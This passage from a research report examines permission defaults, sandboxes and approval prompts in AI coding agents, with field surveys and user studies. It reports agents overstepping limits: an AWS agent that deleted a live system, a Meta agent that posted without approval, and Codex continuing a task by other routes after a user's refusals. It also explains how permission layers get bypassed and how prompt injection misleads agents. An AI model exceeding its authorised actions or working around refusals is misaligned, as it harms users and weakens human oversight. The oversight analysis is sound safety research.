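| 2026.3.31 | Probably allow rules and prompts | Probably asked before running most host commands |
| 2026.4.2 | Full access, no prompts | Ran commands without asking |
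| 2026.5.7 | Full access, no prompts | Same, with `auto` mode available |
| Late November 2026 | Full access, no prompts | Same, but refuses if a required prompt goes unanswered |

### Strict protections that are switched off

Once someone enables it, OpenClaw's standard Docker or Podman sandbox is much stricter than Docker's own defaults. It has no network access or Linux capabilities, its system files are read-only, and it runs programs as an ordinary user. OpenClaw also prevents operators from sharing certain credential and system directories with the sandbox, even if they use the override that allows other outside directories.

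OpenClaw's defaults are strict about who can reach the agent. The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and it refuses to listen more widely unless the operator has set up authentication, much like Redis's protected mode. This restriction barely affects someone who uses OpenClaw on one computer, whereas a prompt before each command would interrupt them all day. The difference fits the explanation that projects turn on secure defaults when they are easy to comply with.

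OpenClaw's tool for editing several files at once is also limited to the agent's workspace unless the operator allows more. But as with the other file tools, the agent can bypass this limit by using the unrestricted shell.

Operators can tighten the policy with one command, `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`. This preset requires an allow rule or a person's approval for each host command, and refuses the command if nobody answers the prompt. These settings are close to those OpenClaw documented before April. An operator has to stop a running gateway first, but most of the work is answering prompts afterwards.

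### Claude Code replaces manual approval with a reviewer

Anthropic had a similar choice between prompts and a reviewing model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Claude Code would start in auto mode by default for customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and the change took effect on 14 August.

If the reviewing model blocks a risky action, Claude tries another way to do the task. Anthropic said auto mode would let Claude work unattended for longer, and that auto mode had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in Anthropic's own tests.

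The August change didn't apply to Enterprise customers. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic promised to e-mail Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organizations. The company also announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

When GitHub made read-only tokens the default, it exempted existing organisations. Anthropic instead based its exemption on the customer's plan. One likely reason is that a large organisation may have built its own rules around manual approval, and its administrators need time to decide whether an automated reviewer satisfies those rules.

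According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code mode that asks about every action appears on screen as "Manual", but its value in configuration files is `default`. An operator who writes `default` to get the company's standard setting therefore gets manual approval instead. Version 2.1.200 added `manual` as another name for the same value.

Operators can supplement a mode with rules for particular tools. A deny rule blocks the matching action in every mode, even `bypassPermissions`, which skips nearly all other checks. Claude Code also has a list of protected paths. According to Anthropic, writes to these paths are approved automatically only in `bypassPermissions` mode and in some planning sessions where that mode is available.

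Claude Code's shell sandbox is separate from auto mode, which can be used with or without it. When both are on, the model reviews commands and the sandbox limits the ones the model allows. On Linux, the sandbox needs two extra programs, one to isolate files and another to route network traffic.

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. An operator might enable the sandbox on a laptop and later copy the settings to a server that lacks a program the sandbox needs. The configuration would still list the sandbox as enabled, but commands would run without its protection. Anthropic offers the `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes Claude Code stop instead, for organisations that require sandboxing. OpenClaw stops by default when someone explicitly requests a sandbox that doesn't exist.

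### Codex starts inside a sandbox

Codex lets an agent work freely within a boundary and asks about actions that cross it. By default, the agent can change files in its workspace, usually the project's folder, but it has no network access.

When a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test, it can read and edit the code and run the tests without asking for permission. If it then needs to download a library, the sandbox blocks the connection and Codex has to request permission. The developer can answer the request, or a reviewing model called Guardian can if the developer has chosen to use it.

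This approach reduces the number of prompts but still checks actions that could affect the rest of the machine. If an agent reads a malicious instruction to send a password to a stranger, the sandbox blocks the attempt, even if a reviewer would have missed the trick. But the sandbox doesn't protect the project itself, so the agent can still delete the developer's code or add a flaw to it, and the developer may later run that code outside the sandbox.

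Operators can remove both protections by setting the sandbox to `danger-full-access` and approvals to `never`. The name `danger-full-access` at least makes the risk clear to anyone who reads the configuration.

A workspace sandbox suits a coding agent because it does most of its work in one folder. OpenClaw is also meant to handle messages, browsers and other devices, so the same sandbox would interfere with much of what people install it for. This could explain part of the difference between the two defaults, but not why OpenClaw also leaves `auto` mode off, since that mode can review a command wherever it runs.

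### Exposing a tool and authorizing one call

A developer exposes a tool by telling the model that the tool exists and how to call it. Authorizing a call means deciding whether the agent may use the tool now, with these arguments. For example, an agent with access to an e-mail tool can propose a message to anyone, and authorizing that call means checking the message's recipient and text before it goes out.

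In the libraries, exposure usually amounted to authorization as of late 2025. Once a developer had given an agent a tool, it ran whenever the model called it, unless the developer added a check. Each library offered a different way to involve a person:

- **LangGraph** had a function called `interrupt`, which a developer could place before a risky step to pause the program until someone responded.
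- **CrewAI** had an option called `human_input`, which was off by default. It asked a person to review the result of a task, by which time the agent might already have sent an e-mail or deleted a file.
- **Microsoft Agent Framework** let a developer mark individual functions as requiring approval.

An agent built with these libraries starts with few powers, which is consistent with least privilege. CrewAI also left code execution off and, if a developer enabled it, ran the code in a Docker container by default. But a developer who adds one broad tool, such as a shell, gives the agent most of the machine's powers. The library's maintainers can't easily write a safe rule for that tool because they don't know what the finished agent is for.

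OpenClaw has separate settings for which tools an agent gets and which commands it may run. An operator can withhold the shell tool from an agent that only handles messages, even if the approval policy would permit every command. Withholding the tool is the stronger protection because the agent then can't request a shell command at all.

Showing a person the text of a command isn't enough to authorize it properly, because an attacker could change a script after the person approves it but before it runs. When OpenClaw requires approval, it also records the directory, the arguments and the program that the command will start, and tries to identify the script file involved. If that file changes after approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. If a script needs this check and OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file for it, OpenClaw doesn't offer an approved run. The developers describe this protection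 as incomplete, since a script can load other files that the check doesn't cover.

Allow rules have the same problem over a longer period. An operator can write a rule that lets `python3` run only one named script without a prompt, but this restriction holds only if no broader rule covers the same program. If a second rule allows `python3` with any arguments, other scripts also run without a prompt.

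Interpreters also accept code written directly in a command, which leaves no script file to check. OpenClaw has a setting that requires review or approval for many such commands, including those using Python, Node.js and `sed`. The setting is off by default. In some sessions with full access, OpenClaw skips the check even if the operator has turned it on.

### MCP leaves the decision to each client

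MCP's defaults can affect every framework that supports it. The protocol makes authorization optional, so a server's author can require clients to present a credential or accept anyone who connects. Optional authorization suits a small server that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions from only one program, but it is riskier for a server on the internet that can read a company's files.

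Even when a server requires a credential, the credential only establishes which client or user may connect and what they may access, not whether the user wanted a particular call. An agent misled by a malicious document can use a valid credential to delete the user's files, and the server will process the deletion as an ordinary request from an authorized client.

A server's author can also attach annotations, which describe how a tool behaves. The default assumptions are cautious:

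| If the author doesn't specify | A client should assume |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool only reads data | It may change something |
| Whether its changes can be destructive | They can be |
| Whether repeating a call has further effects | It may |
| Whether it deals with outside systems | It does |

A client could use these assumptions to prompt the user before every call to a tool with no annotations. But annotations are only hints. The protocol doesn't require clients to prompt, and it can't stop an author from labelling a destructive tool as read-only. The specification therefore tells clients not to trust annotations from untrusted servers.

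A program such as curl both sets its secure default and enforces it by refusing connections that don't meet it. In MCP, the server's author describes the tool, and the agent framework decides whether to act on that description. Two frameworks can therefore connect to the same server and treat the same unlabelled tool differently, with one asking the user first and the other running it immediately.

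Frameworks can add their own limits. When OpenClaw runs Codex, for example, an operator can require a prompt for every tool on a particular MCP server. That setting overrides any earlier "always" answer, so the operator doesn't have to find and delete each stored permission.

### How another layer can undo a default

People often run one agent through another program, which may start it with different settings. In May 2026, OpenClaw launched Claude Code with `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` whenever OpenClaw's own policy was YOLO. YOLO was OpenClaw's default, so someone who installed both programs, changed no settings, and ran Claude Code through OpenClaw got it without approval prompts. Claude Code still asked for approval by default when people started it themselves.

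Other programs built on coding agents can also disable their permission prompts. Paperclip, which manages teams of agents, reportedly launched Claude Code this way. Developers have an obvious reason to do this, because a background agent stops if nobody answers its prompts. Passwordless sudo on cloud servers solves a similar problem.

By late November, OpenClaw had switched to launching Claude Code in the default permission mode, even if the operator's launch options requested `bypassPermissions`. OpenClaw now receives Claude Code's permission requests and answers them according to its own policy.

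This change helps operators with a strict policy, because OpenClaw can now enforce that policy inside Claude Code. It probably matters much less for a default installation, where OpenClaw's policy is still YOLO. Claude Code may request permission there, but OpenClaw grants it without asking the user. A reviewer who looked only at the launch command would wrongly conclude that users see permission prompts again.

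The outer program can also tighten the settings. When an operator runs Codex through OpenClaw in `auto` mode, OpenClaw overrides any Codex configuration that turns off both the sandbox and approvals. It instead requests reviewed approvals and, typically, a sandbox limited to the workspace. In `deny` and `allowlist` modes, it blocks Codex from running any local commands.

Some permission layers have to be configured separately. OpenClaw can run agents through a plug-in called ACPX, whose sessions have no terminal in which to answer a permission prompt. ACPX has its own options for approving reads, approving everything or refusing everything, and these don't change OpenClaw's policy for host commands.

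Claude Code's deny rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, so an outer program can't remove an operator's ban on a particular tool merely by selecting that mode. However, the mode, which Paperclip and OpenClaw selected, turns off nearly all permission prompts.

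## Field data: the permissions operators grant to their agents

By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking the operator. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most of its users before running commands. Field data on the two programs can therefore show whether operators tighten a loose default and whether they keep a strict one.

### Public OpenClaw configurations

OpenClaw keeps its main settings in `openclaw.json`, and some people store a copy on GitHub. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected every copy that was publicly indexed there on 27 April 2026. It found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 files remained after duplicates and unparseable files were removed.

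The most useful files are 36 backups of configurations that someone had run. Another 14 came from active deployments, and most of the rest were templates for other people to copy.

| Type of file | Files | Restricted commands | Turned on the sandbox | Set up gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
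| All parsed files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Finding no restrictions in 36 backups doesn't prove that no operator uses them. If 5% of operators restricted commands, there would still be about a 16% chance (0.95³⁶) of finding no restrictions in 36 randomly chosen backups. The chance falls to 2.5% when the true rate is 9.7%, which is why Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 9.7%. For the 14 active deployments alone, the same method gives an upper limit of about 23%.

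The interval accounts only for sampling error, and these files weren't a random sample. Companies usually keep their configurations in private repositories, and a cautious person may not want to publish a file that can contain passwords. Both tendencies would make public files less restrictive than typical ones. But people who back up their settings on GitHub are probably more technical than the average user, which could raise the share with a gateway password.

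The survey may have missed some restrictions too. If an operator had tightened only the separate policy on the machine that runs the commands, their `openclaw.json` would look unrestricted. The settings the researchers listed apply to the whole installation, so the survey may also have left out limits on individual agents.

Of the 36 backups, 29 set a password or token for the gateway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these operators thought about security but protected the wrong boundary. A gateway password keeps strangers from giving the agent orders, but it doesn't limit what the agent does after reading a malicious web page.

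Some of the 29 operators may have set passwords only because OpenClaw does not accept connections from other machines until they set up authentication. It does not similarly require them to restrict commands.

### What a blank setting reveals

The survey's zeros include both operators who chose full access and operators who never changed the setting. Full access can be a reasonable choice, for instance on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable.

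Other operators may not know that they have a choice. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three barriers for people without technical training: they may not understand the risk, may not know what to do about it, or may be unable to carry out the instructions. The argument draws on earlier usability research, not a count of OpenClaw users, and it probably fits other users better than those who publish their configuration files.

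A blank setting can also have different effects in different versions. The researchers collected their files less than four weeks after release 2026.4.2 removed the default prompts. Someone who saved a configuration in late March and then updated could have lost the prompts without editing the file.

Even an explicit setting may not show what happened. One user reported that choosing `full` had no effect in version 2026.3.31.

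A better survey would record the rules in effect. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox explain` prints how the program will run commands. Researchers could ask a sample of operators to run it and send the output with their version number. Until then, the public files are fair evidence that few operators add restrictions, but poor evidence of why.

### Claude Code's users loosen a strict default

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code cover its active users, not just those who publish their settings. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported that:

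- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python.
- 62% had used `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all checks, or had clicked "don't ask again" for the shell.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

An interpreter rule names one program but lets the agent run any code that program accepts. The rule `Bash(python:*)` matches any command that begins with `python`, and a developer might add it so the agent can run tests without interruption. But Python also accepts code typed directly into the command, and that code can start a shell. The agent could delete a folder or upload a file with two lines of Python, even though Claude Code would have asked about the usual shell command for the same job.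 Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent" to allowing everything. Administrators face the same weakness when they let someone run an interpreter through sudo.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear how common these rules are. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, then 48% had given the agent nearly full use of the shell, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people with a rule, then about 24% of users had given the agent that much access. Either figure would be high for a setting that people have to write themselves.

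The 62% is harder to interpret because it counts people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command along with people who bypass every check. The session figure can't be converted to a share of people, since a few heavy users could account for many sessions. Some of those sessions may also have run inside a container, where skipping the prompts is less dangerous.

These figures still show that many people loosen a check that keeps interrupting them. Only about 1% of Android apps loosened the rule against trusting certificate authorities added by the user, a rule most developers never notice. This difference fits the prediction that operators keep silent checks more often than interrupting ones. The comparison is rough, because Claude Code offers "don't ask again" in the prompt itself, while an Android developer has to edit a file.

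Anthropic also reported that the share of users with these rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule stays in the file until someone deletes it, so the share would grow somewhat even if people wrote new rules at a constant rate.

Counts made after August will need more care, because in auto mode Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and sends those commands to the reviewing model. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A researcher who found `Bash(python:*)` in a file would therefore need to know which mode the person used.

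### Half an hour a day

Some OpenClaw operators did turn approvals on. Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub issues, reported between February and April 2026, about failures in the approval system. In one, an operator downgraded after finding that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to 83 to 125 hours, more than in the earlier example of someone who answers 100 prompts a day.

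In another report, a user chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the name of the current account. OpenClaw instead stored permission for `/bin/zsh`, the shell that had run the command. The shell could then run other commands without approval, so an exception meant for one command had in effect switched the check off.

The fourteen complaints show that an operator could accept the stricter setting, do the extra work and still get little protection, but they can't show how often this happened.

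### OpenClaw gateways on the internet

Reports in 2026 put the number of OpenClaw gateways "exposed" to the internet at anywhere from a few hundred to 250,000. The estimates vary mostly because they were made at different times and with different methods.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes the earliest count of exposed OpenClaw instances, made by an unnamed security researcher. Two companies that scan the internet then reported their own counts, Censys in *OpenClaw in the Wild* and SecurityScorecard in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's first exact figures, and longform.social gives a later figure from Censys. The largest number comes from a public list described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed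 Online*.

| Date | Who counted | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | Unnamed researcher | Not described | Hundreds of control interfaces |
| 31 January 2026 | Censys | Titles of web pages | 21,639 |
| By 9 February 2026 | SecurityScorecard | Scan of the whole internet | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
| Early 2026 | SecurityScorecard | Running count from the same project | More than 135,000 |
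| 31 March 2026 | Censys | Recognising the program by its responses | 63,070 |
| Undated | Public "watchboard" | List of individual gateways | 250,586 |

The most widely repeated count of exposed OpenClaw instances is 135,000. United Nations University repeats it without naming a scanner, but a news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, attributes it to SecurityScorecard. The company found more than 40,000 instances in its first 24 hours of scanning, and its public dashboard updated every 15 minutes, so the two counts come from the same project at different times.

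The share of gateways with known flaws changed as well. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's own article put the share at 35.4%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a narrower count of 12,812 gateways that an attacker might be able to use to run code.

Censys's figure for the end of March is less than half of 135,000, but operators hadn't necessarily taken gateways offline. The companies may differ in how they recognise the program, how long they keep an old result and whether they count one machine twice. In its first search, Censys looked for pages with OpenClaw's two earlier names, so it could have missed copies that already used the new one.

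Most of the exposed gateways Censys found in January required a token, so a stranger could reach the login page but not use the gateway without one. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a University of Hong Kong alert, cites a much smaller number, just over 900, that had no authentication. The scans of MongoDB and Redis described earlier were more informative because they tested whether an outsider could get in.

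The scans show that many installations no longer had OpenClaw's default network setting, which accepts connections only from the same machine, but not who changed it. At least 30% of the gateways in Censys's first scan appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud service, though Censys warned that its view of the internet probably inflated this share. People who rent a server need remote access to it, and a hosting company's template may have opened the gateway for them, as a container image did with Redis.

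None of these counts measures what the agents behind the gateways are allowed to do. An operator could confine an agent to a sandbox even though its gateway is exposed, or grant full permissions to an agent behind a hidden gateway.

### MCP servers that answer strangers

Scans of MCP servers come closer to measuring permissions, because a server lists its tools for any client it accepts. Goldberg's early study, *Exposing the Unseen*, reported 1,862 servers on the public internet. His team checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization. Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* attributed this to authorization being optional in the protocol.

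Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a larger scan, which began on 24 April 2026. The company's software connected to each server, completed the protocol's opening exchange and recorded the tools the server offered, but never ran them. After four days, it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses. By 6 May the total exceeded 21,000, though much of that increase may have come from a new scanner finding servers that already existed.

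Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools and placed 687 in a group that controls the underlying system. About 90 offered a tool with a name such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`. One appeared to run on a personal laptop, with tools for using its shell and reading its clipboard.

A tool's name doesn't prove that the tool works, because the server might require a credential to use it or might be a decoy. Censys suspected that a server named `prod-corp-mcp-server`, which displayed what looked like a company's secret keys, was a decoy. The number of services also overstates the number of operators, since 319 of the services belonged to one family of near-identical local information servers.

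About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Many operators were therefore probably running software that someone else had written, and may have inherited its author's choice about authentication.

### What operators build for themselves

OpenClaw users also share templates for an agent's character. These are usually `SOUL.md` files, plain-language instructions that OpenClaw gives the model at the start of every session. Zhang and colleagues downloaded all 393 templates from the two largest community collections and found that 177 (45%) contained some instruction about security, such as never to record secret keys.

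Neither collection included an `openclaw.json` file, so the templates couldn't restrict commands or turn on a sandbox. An instruction such as "ask before you delete anything" may make the model less likely to propose a deletion. But if the model proposes one anyway, the framework checks its settings, not the template, and OpenClaw's default settings let the command run. Someone who copies a carefully worded template could easily believe, wrongly, that it limits what the agent can do.

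A template without security instructions isn't necessarily unsafe, because its user may have strict settings elsewhere. The survey of configurations suggests that few do.

Other operators limit what the agent can reach. The password manager company 1Password described a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate computer and gave it its own e-mail address and password account. This separation works even if the model ignores its instructions, since the agent can't open an account whose password it doesn't have. But it requires a second computer and protects only what the owner keeps off that machine.

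Companies can set agent permissions for all their staff. Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic describes, used centrally managed settings to put Claude Code in auto mode for its 550 employees, and no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. Another customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because frequent permission prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included an action that the reviewing model refused.

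OpenClaw is harder to adapt to an organisation because its developers designed it for one person. United Nations University warns that its default session mode puts everyone's conversations into one shared context, so one user's files and keys can become visible to another. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) states that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default, but gives no figures.

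The software Lin announced began as an internal project at OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation that runs OpenClaw. It separates trusted from untrusted work and adds sandboxes, reviewer models and detailed permissions. In September 2026, Lin considered it ready for internal trials, and a full release was planned for later that year.

OpenAI's own agents show that a company can grant broad access and still enforce limits. Lin says the company runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases and plug-ins. One of them, Androidclaw, can trace a fault, write a repair and merge it into the product. OpenAI describes running persistent agents inside Codex's sandbox, managed by trusted services, with automatic review, a separate identity for each agent and monitoring of their actions. Few individuals could build all this, so OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to how an ordinary installation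 with the same access would fare.

Large companies make mistakes with permissions too. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone at Amazon Web Services had misconfigured an agent's permissions. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A second employee followed the advice and exposed sensitive company and customer information to staff. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone looked at the information.

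## Experiments and interviews: how well people judge permission requests

Many operators turn off their agents' approval prompts. How much protection they lose depends on how often they would have refused a dangerous request, which several recent experiments have measured.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments when it announced that automatic review would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

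The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

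The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, the late results may come from less careful testers.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone in a test environment might assume that no command could do much harm, so 13.6% may understate how often people protect their own files. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that automatic review was better than constant prompts. But he noted that automatic review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims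 about prompt injection.

The results also don't include how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured this separately in March, using 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and found that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

That low figure came at a price. The reviewer works in two stages, a quick filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags:

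| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The last column comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

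### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't automatically accept whatever they see. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous command. Reviewing plans may still be a better use of people's limited attention, since one decision covers many later steps.

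Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

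This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose automatic review may have been more experienced or doing less risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automatically reviewed sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, serious harm would have been more common overall with automatic review.

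Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people's attention declines with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

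The code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was sensible. But the reviewers who began approving much more also reduced their comments the most, which is consistent with declining attention. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

### Case-by-case approval in a simulated day

People did much better at refusing unwanted actions in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

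Each participant used one of three permission systems:

| System | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approves each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant sets standing rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some participants in the standing-rules group joined later without random assignment, but the original randomised sample gave similar results.

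The standing rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "forbid" or "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions it asked about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically because a participant had chosen "allow".

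Some of these approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day began, when they answered questions about similar actions. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but an "ask" rule did not enforce their earlier preference.

Claude Code's users often make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. This may be because they often write an allow rule after prompts have repeatedly interrupted them, whereas Yan's participants set their rules before the assistant had asked them anything.

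### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Case-by-case approval performed worst in Anthropic's study but had the highest blocking rate in Yan's. Much of the apparent conflict arises because "automatic review" meant different things in the two studies. Anthropic's reviewer blocked commands itself, while Yan's could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions, so participants made the final decision on each.

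If that reviewer had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the tasks required, including the airport ride.

The experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People outside the software industry |
| Their main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
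| Length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | At most 18 prompts |
| Unwanted requests | One per session | Seven among 18 actions |
| What counted as a failure | Approving a clearly dangerous command | Allowing an action outside the assigned tasks |
| Unwanted requests refused, case by case | 13.6% | About 60% |

Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so session length can't explain the whole gap. The testers were also busy with other work and had to interpret commands, whereas Yan's participants read plain descriptions and had no other task. Frequent unwanted requests may also have kept Yan's participants alert.

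The two kinds of failure also differ in seriousness. In Yan's case-by-case group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. The task hadn't asked for a call, but many travellers would welcome one. Approving it is much less serious than approving a command that destroys someone's work.

Because these differences occurred together, the two experiments can't show how much each difference mattered. Neither experiment suggests that people are a dependable last safeguard, since even Yan's most successful group allowed about 40% of the overreach.

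### Better prompts take longer to read

Better explanations in prompts might help people judge requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, and many of those looked harmless unless the person knew what the agent had done earlier.

In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. A person can spot the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the original instruction.

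Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

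More information was associated with fewer unsafe approvals. Arranging the facts may have reduced them further, but this is less certain because the estimated difference between the last two rows ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one. An operator would spend about 55 minutes a day answering 100 of them, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. Better prompts could therefore give operators another reason to turn prompts off, unless the framework also asks less often. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to such prompts after weeks in which nearly every request was safe.

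Reports of real damage suggest that both the number of prompts and their content matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and in 31, some overlapping with the 80, the prompt didn't explain the effect on files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

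### What practitioners say they do

In interviews and surveys, people can explain why they approve permission requests, but they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107 people, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

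The practitioners didn't treat all requests alike. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. The survey also asked what they would never allow:

| Access | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| E-mail or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Root or sudo | 56.1% |
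| Deletion | 23.4% |

On a cloud server with passwordless sudo, an agent with an unrestricted shell can already act as root, so the user may never get a chance to refuse.

One interviewee said that after they refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued the work another way. They couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected their refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out every way of achieving the same result.

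*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers felt they had little control over an agent even when they could set limits in advance. They also oversaw agents by planning the work with them, watching them act and checking the result. Someone who approves commands quickly may therefore inspect the finished work closely. That inspection can catch faulty code, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending a password to a stranger.

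The survey is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each habit is. Salerno and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to respond.

### Sharing data the agent doesn't need

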